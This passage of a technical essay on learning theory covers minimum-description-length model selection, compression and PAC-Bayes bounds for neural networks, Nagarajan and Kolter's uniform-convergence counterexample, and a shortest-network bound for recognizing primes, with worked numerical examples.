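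With 1,000 training examples, the first bit makes about 100 mistakes, and listing them takes about 464 bits, which brings the total to roughly 468. Any other bit matches all 1,000 labels with probability 0.75^1000, or about 1 in 2^415. Because the string is endless, some bit matches them all, usually at a position near 2^415. Stating that position takes about 432 bits in a prefix-free code, and there are no mistakes to list. Since 432 is less than 468, the rule picks this bit, which has no training errors but is wrong on 25% of new examples.

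The description-length bound is lower for the right hypothesis. At δ = 0.01, it limits the expected error to about 16% for the first bit and 39% for the lucky hypothesis.

Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2004 that minimizing total description length can fail in this way however many examples there are. Zhu and Srebro found exactly how bad the result can be in the limit. If the best hypothesis has an expected error of q and a short description, the worst case for λ = 1 is

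1 − 2^(−H(q)), where H(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

| Error of the best hypothesis | Grünwald and Langford: worst case is at least | Zhu and Srebro: exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 39.4% |

The result is always better than guessing, but it can be many times the best possible error when that error is small.

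A larger λ solves the problem. The square-root bound corresponds roughly to λ = √m, so with 50,000 examples a bit of model should count about 224 times as much as a bit of data. Zhu and Srebro prove that with this λ the error approaches that of the best hypothesis at a rate of about 1/√m. Any λ that grows without limit as m increases, but more slowly than m/log m, also works eventually. If λ is more than about ten times m, the rule can select a short hypothesis that is little better than guessing, regardless of the data.

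The failure at λ = 1 depends on the kind of noise. In the example, the other bits also contain information about the label, so they partly predict when the first bit gives the wrong label. If nothing in the input predicts which labels are wrong, minimizing total description length reaches the best error in the limit. But no fixed number of examples is enough to get close to that error for every code and every source of data.

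Lotfi and colleagues found that choosing networks by total description length led to larger ones than choosing by their bound. Their experiment doesn't show which choice was better, because larger networks usually predict better and the bound may have been too conservative.

### Certifying a network and explaining it

Wilson argues that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already explain why large networks generalize. If a trained network fits its data and compresses to a small file, the theorem guarantees a low error on new data, whatever other functions the network could have represented. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any such explanation must distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. These bounds do, as in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, where the description length was about 7,400 bits with true labels and 290,000 with random ones.

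As certificates, however, the bounds are weak. For a finished network, 10,000 held-out pictures give a margin of 0.015 at δ = 0.01. The square-root bound matches this with 50,000 training pictures only if the network's description is at most 26 bits long. For a CIFAR-10 network with random starting weights, Lotfi and colleagues limited the error to 58.2%. Wilson calls the bounds surprisingly tight, citing their 16.6% limit, but that figure amounts to a held-out test.

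Unlike a held-out test, a description-length bound leaves all the labelled data available for training and still holds if someone uses it to choose between hypotheses. When people use a held-out test to choose, the usual correction is itself a description-length bound. If someone fixes a thousand networks in advance and keeps the one that does best on 10,000 held-out pictures, identifying that network takes 10 bits, which increases the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

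The bound also links the small generalization gap to a property of the network, its short description. A network could score 91% on the test set because it had found a short rule or for some unknown reason. The bound shows that the short description is enough to keep the gap small, and it predicts how the guarantee changes with more data or a longer description.

This explanation is incomplete because the theorem takes the trained network as given. It shows that the network has a short description, but not why training produced such a network. Requential coding describes the training run itself, but it also only measures the length of the resulting description and doesn't explain why that description is short.

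Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. He suggests that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that also tolerate changes to the weights may take up a much larger share as a network grows. Training could then find them without being biased toward them. In support, he cites experiments in which networks trained on the full data set at every step did nearly as well as those trained on random batches. In other experiments, researchers drew weights at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks could compete with trained ones.

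### Weights that store harmless noise

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that bounds based on uniform convergence can't explain the small generalization gap. They observed that several norm-based bounds grew with more training data, even though the test error fell. They also constructed problems in which the trained model generalizes well but every uniform convergence bound must fail.

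One of these problems uses a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, which reveals the label, and random noise in far more dimensions than there are training examples. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so the weights contain both the signal and the noise of every training example.

Suppose the signal contributes 4 points towards the correct label and a training example's own noise contributes another 32, so the training example scores 36. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to all the stored noise and contributes about 0, so the new input scores about 4 and is still classified correctly. The classifier makes almost no errors on training or new inputs.

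Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, changes each example's score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. This reversed set is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A bound that holds in both directions for every classifier that training typically produces must therefore allow a difference of nearly 100 percentage points between measured and expected error.

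The one-sided description-length bound limits only how far expected error can exceed training error, and on the reversed set expected error is the lower of the two. But the two-sided bound must hold for the reversed set with high probability, so the classifier's description must be at least about 2.9 bits per example. At that length, the one-sided square-root bound is vacuous too. No code fixed in advance can avoid this, because the exact weights contain too much noise from the sample.

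The problem doesn't arise for a modified classifier with all the noise weights set to zero. This classifier uses only the signal, has a short description and makes no mistakes. The original gives the same answers on almost all new inputs, so the modified classifier's short description helps to explain the original's success. But the explanation also requires showing that the stored noise does no harm on new data, and a description-length bound on the modified classifier doesn't show that.

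Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network with one hidden layer trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The network classified new points well but failed on a specially altered copy of its training set. Their examples don't prove that ordinary image networks store noise in this way. If image networks do, that would help explain why most of the informative bounds for them cover only compressed or randomized versions.

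### The shortest network that recognizes primes

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) bound the error of the shortest network that fits the data, but do not consider how to find it. In their main example, the training data are n random whole numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not prime. The learner picks the ReLU network with the shortest description among those that label every training number correctly. The probability that this network misclassifies a new number is at most a constant times (ln N)/n.

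The proof starts from a short program that tests whether a number is prime by multiplying all pairs of smaller numbers. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, in a simple language that Chatterjee and Sudijono define. They translate it into a network by turning each statement into one or more layers and each loop into more than N² copies of the same layers. The network's description only has to list the layers once and give the number of repetitions, so its length grows as ln N, while the number of parameters grows at least as fast as N².

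The shortest network that fits the data can't have a longer description than this one, so the length of this one's description limits the shortest network's error. The learner doesn't need to know anything about prime numbers.

A low error alone would not be impressive, because only about 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. For N = 1,000,000, a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 8% of the time. The guaranteed error is lower than that when n is much larger than (ln N)². For a million numbers, (ln N)² is about 190, so n would not need to be very large if the constant were small.

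But the constant is large: the cube of the program's length times the square of its number of variables, which is about 108,000, times another constant that the paper doesn't specify. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing an error of 1% for numbers up to a million would take about 300 million examples, 300 times as many as there are numbers. The result is informative only for much larger N.

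Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. If a share ρ of the training labels is wrong, the shortest network that fits them all has to store the exceptions. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that its error is at most about ρ(1 + 8c ln N) for large n, where c is the unspecified constant. With c = 1 and N = 1,000,000, this bound exceeds 100% when 1% of the labels are wrong.

Fitting every label exactly corresponds to letting λ go to zero in the rule that Zhu and Srebro study. For some codes, the error can then approach 100% even though a good short hypothesis exists. They report a lower worst-case limit when a hypothesis's description length is the length of its shortest program, as Naren Manoj and Nathan Srebro found in 2023. That limit is 1 − 2^(−H(q)), the same as for total description length, or 27.8% with 10% noise.

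Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to find the shortest network except trying them all, and their theorem doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent. A trained network could fit the same numbers with a much longer description, for example by storing many of them separately, and then the guarantee would not apply. Chatterjee and Sudijono suggest that proving that gradient descent typically finds networks of low complexity could turn their result into a practical bound.
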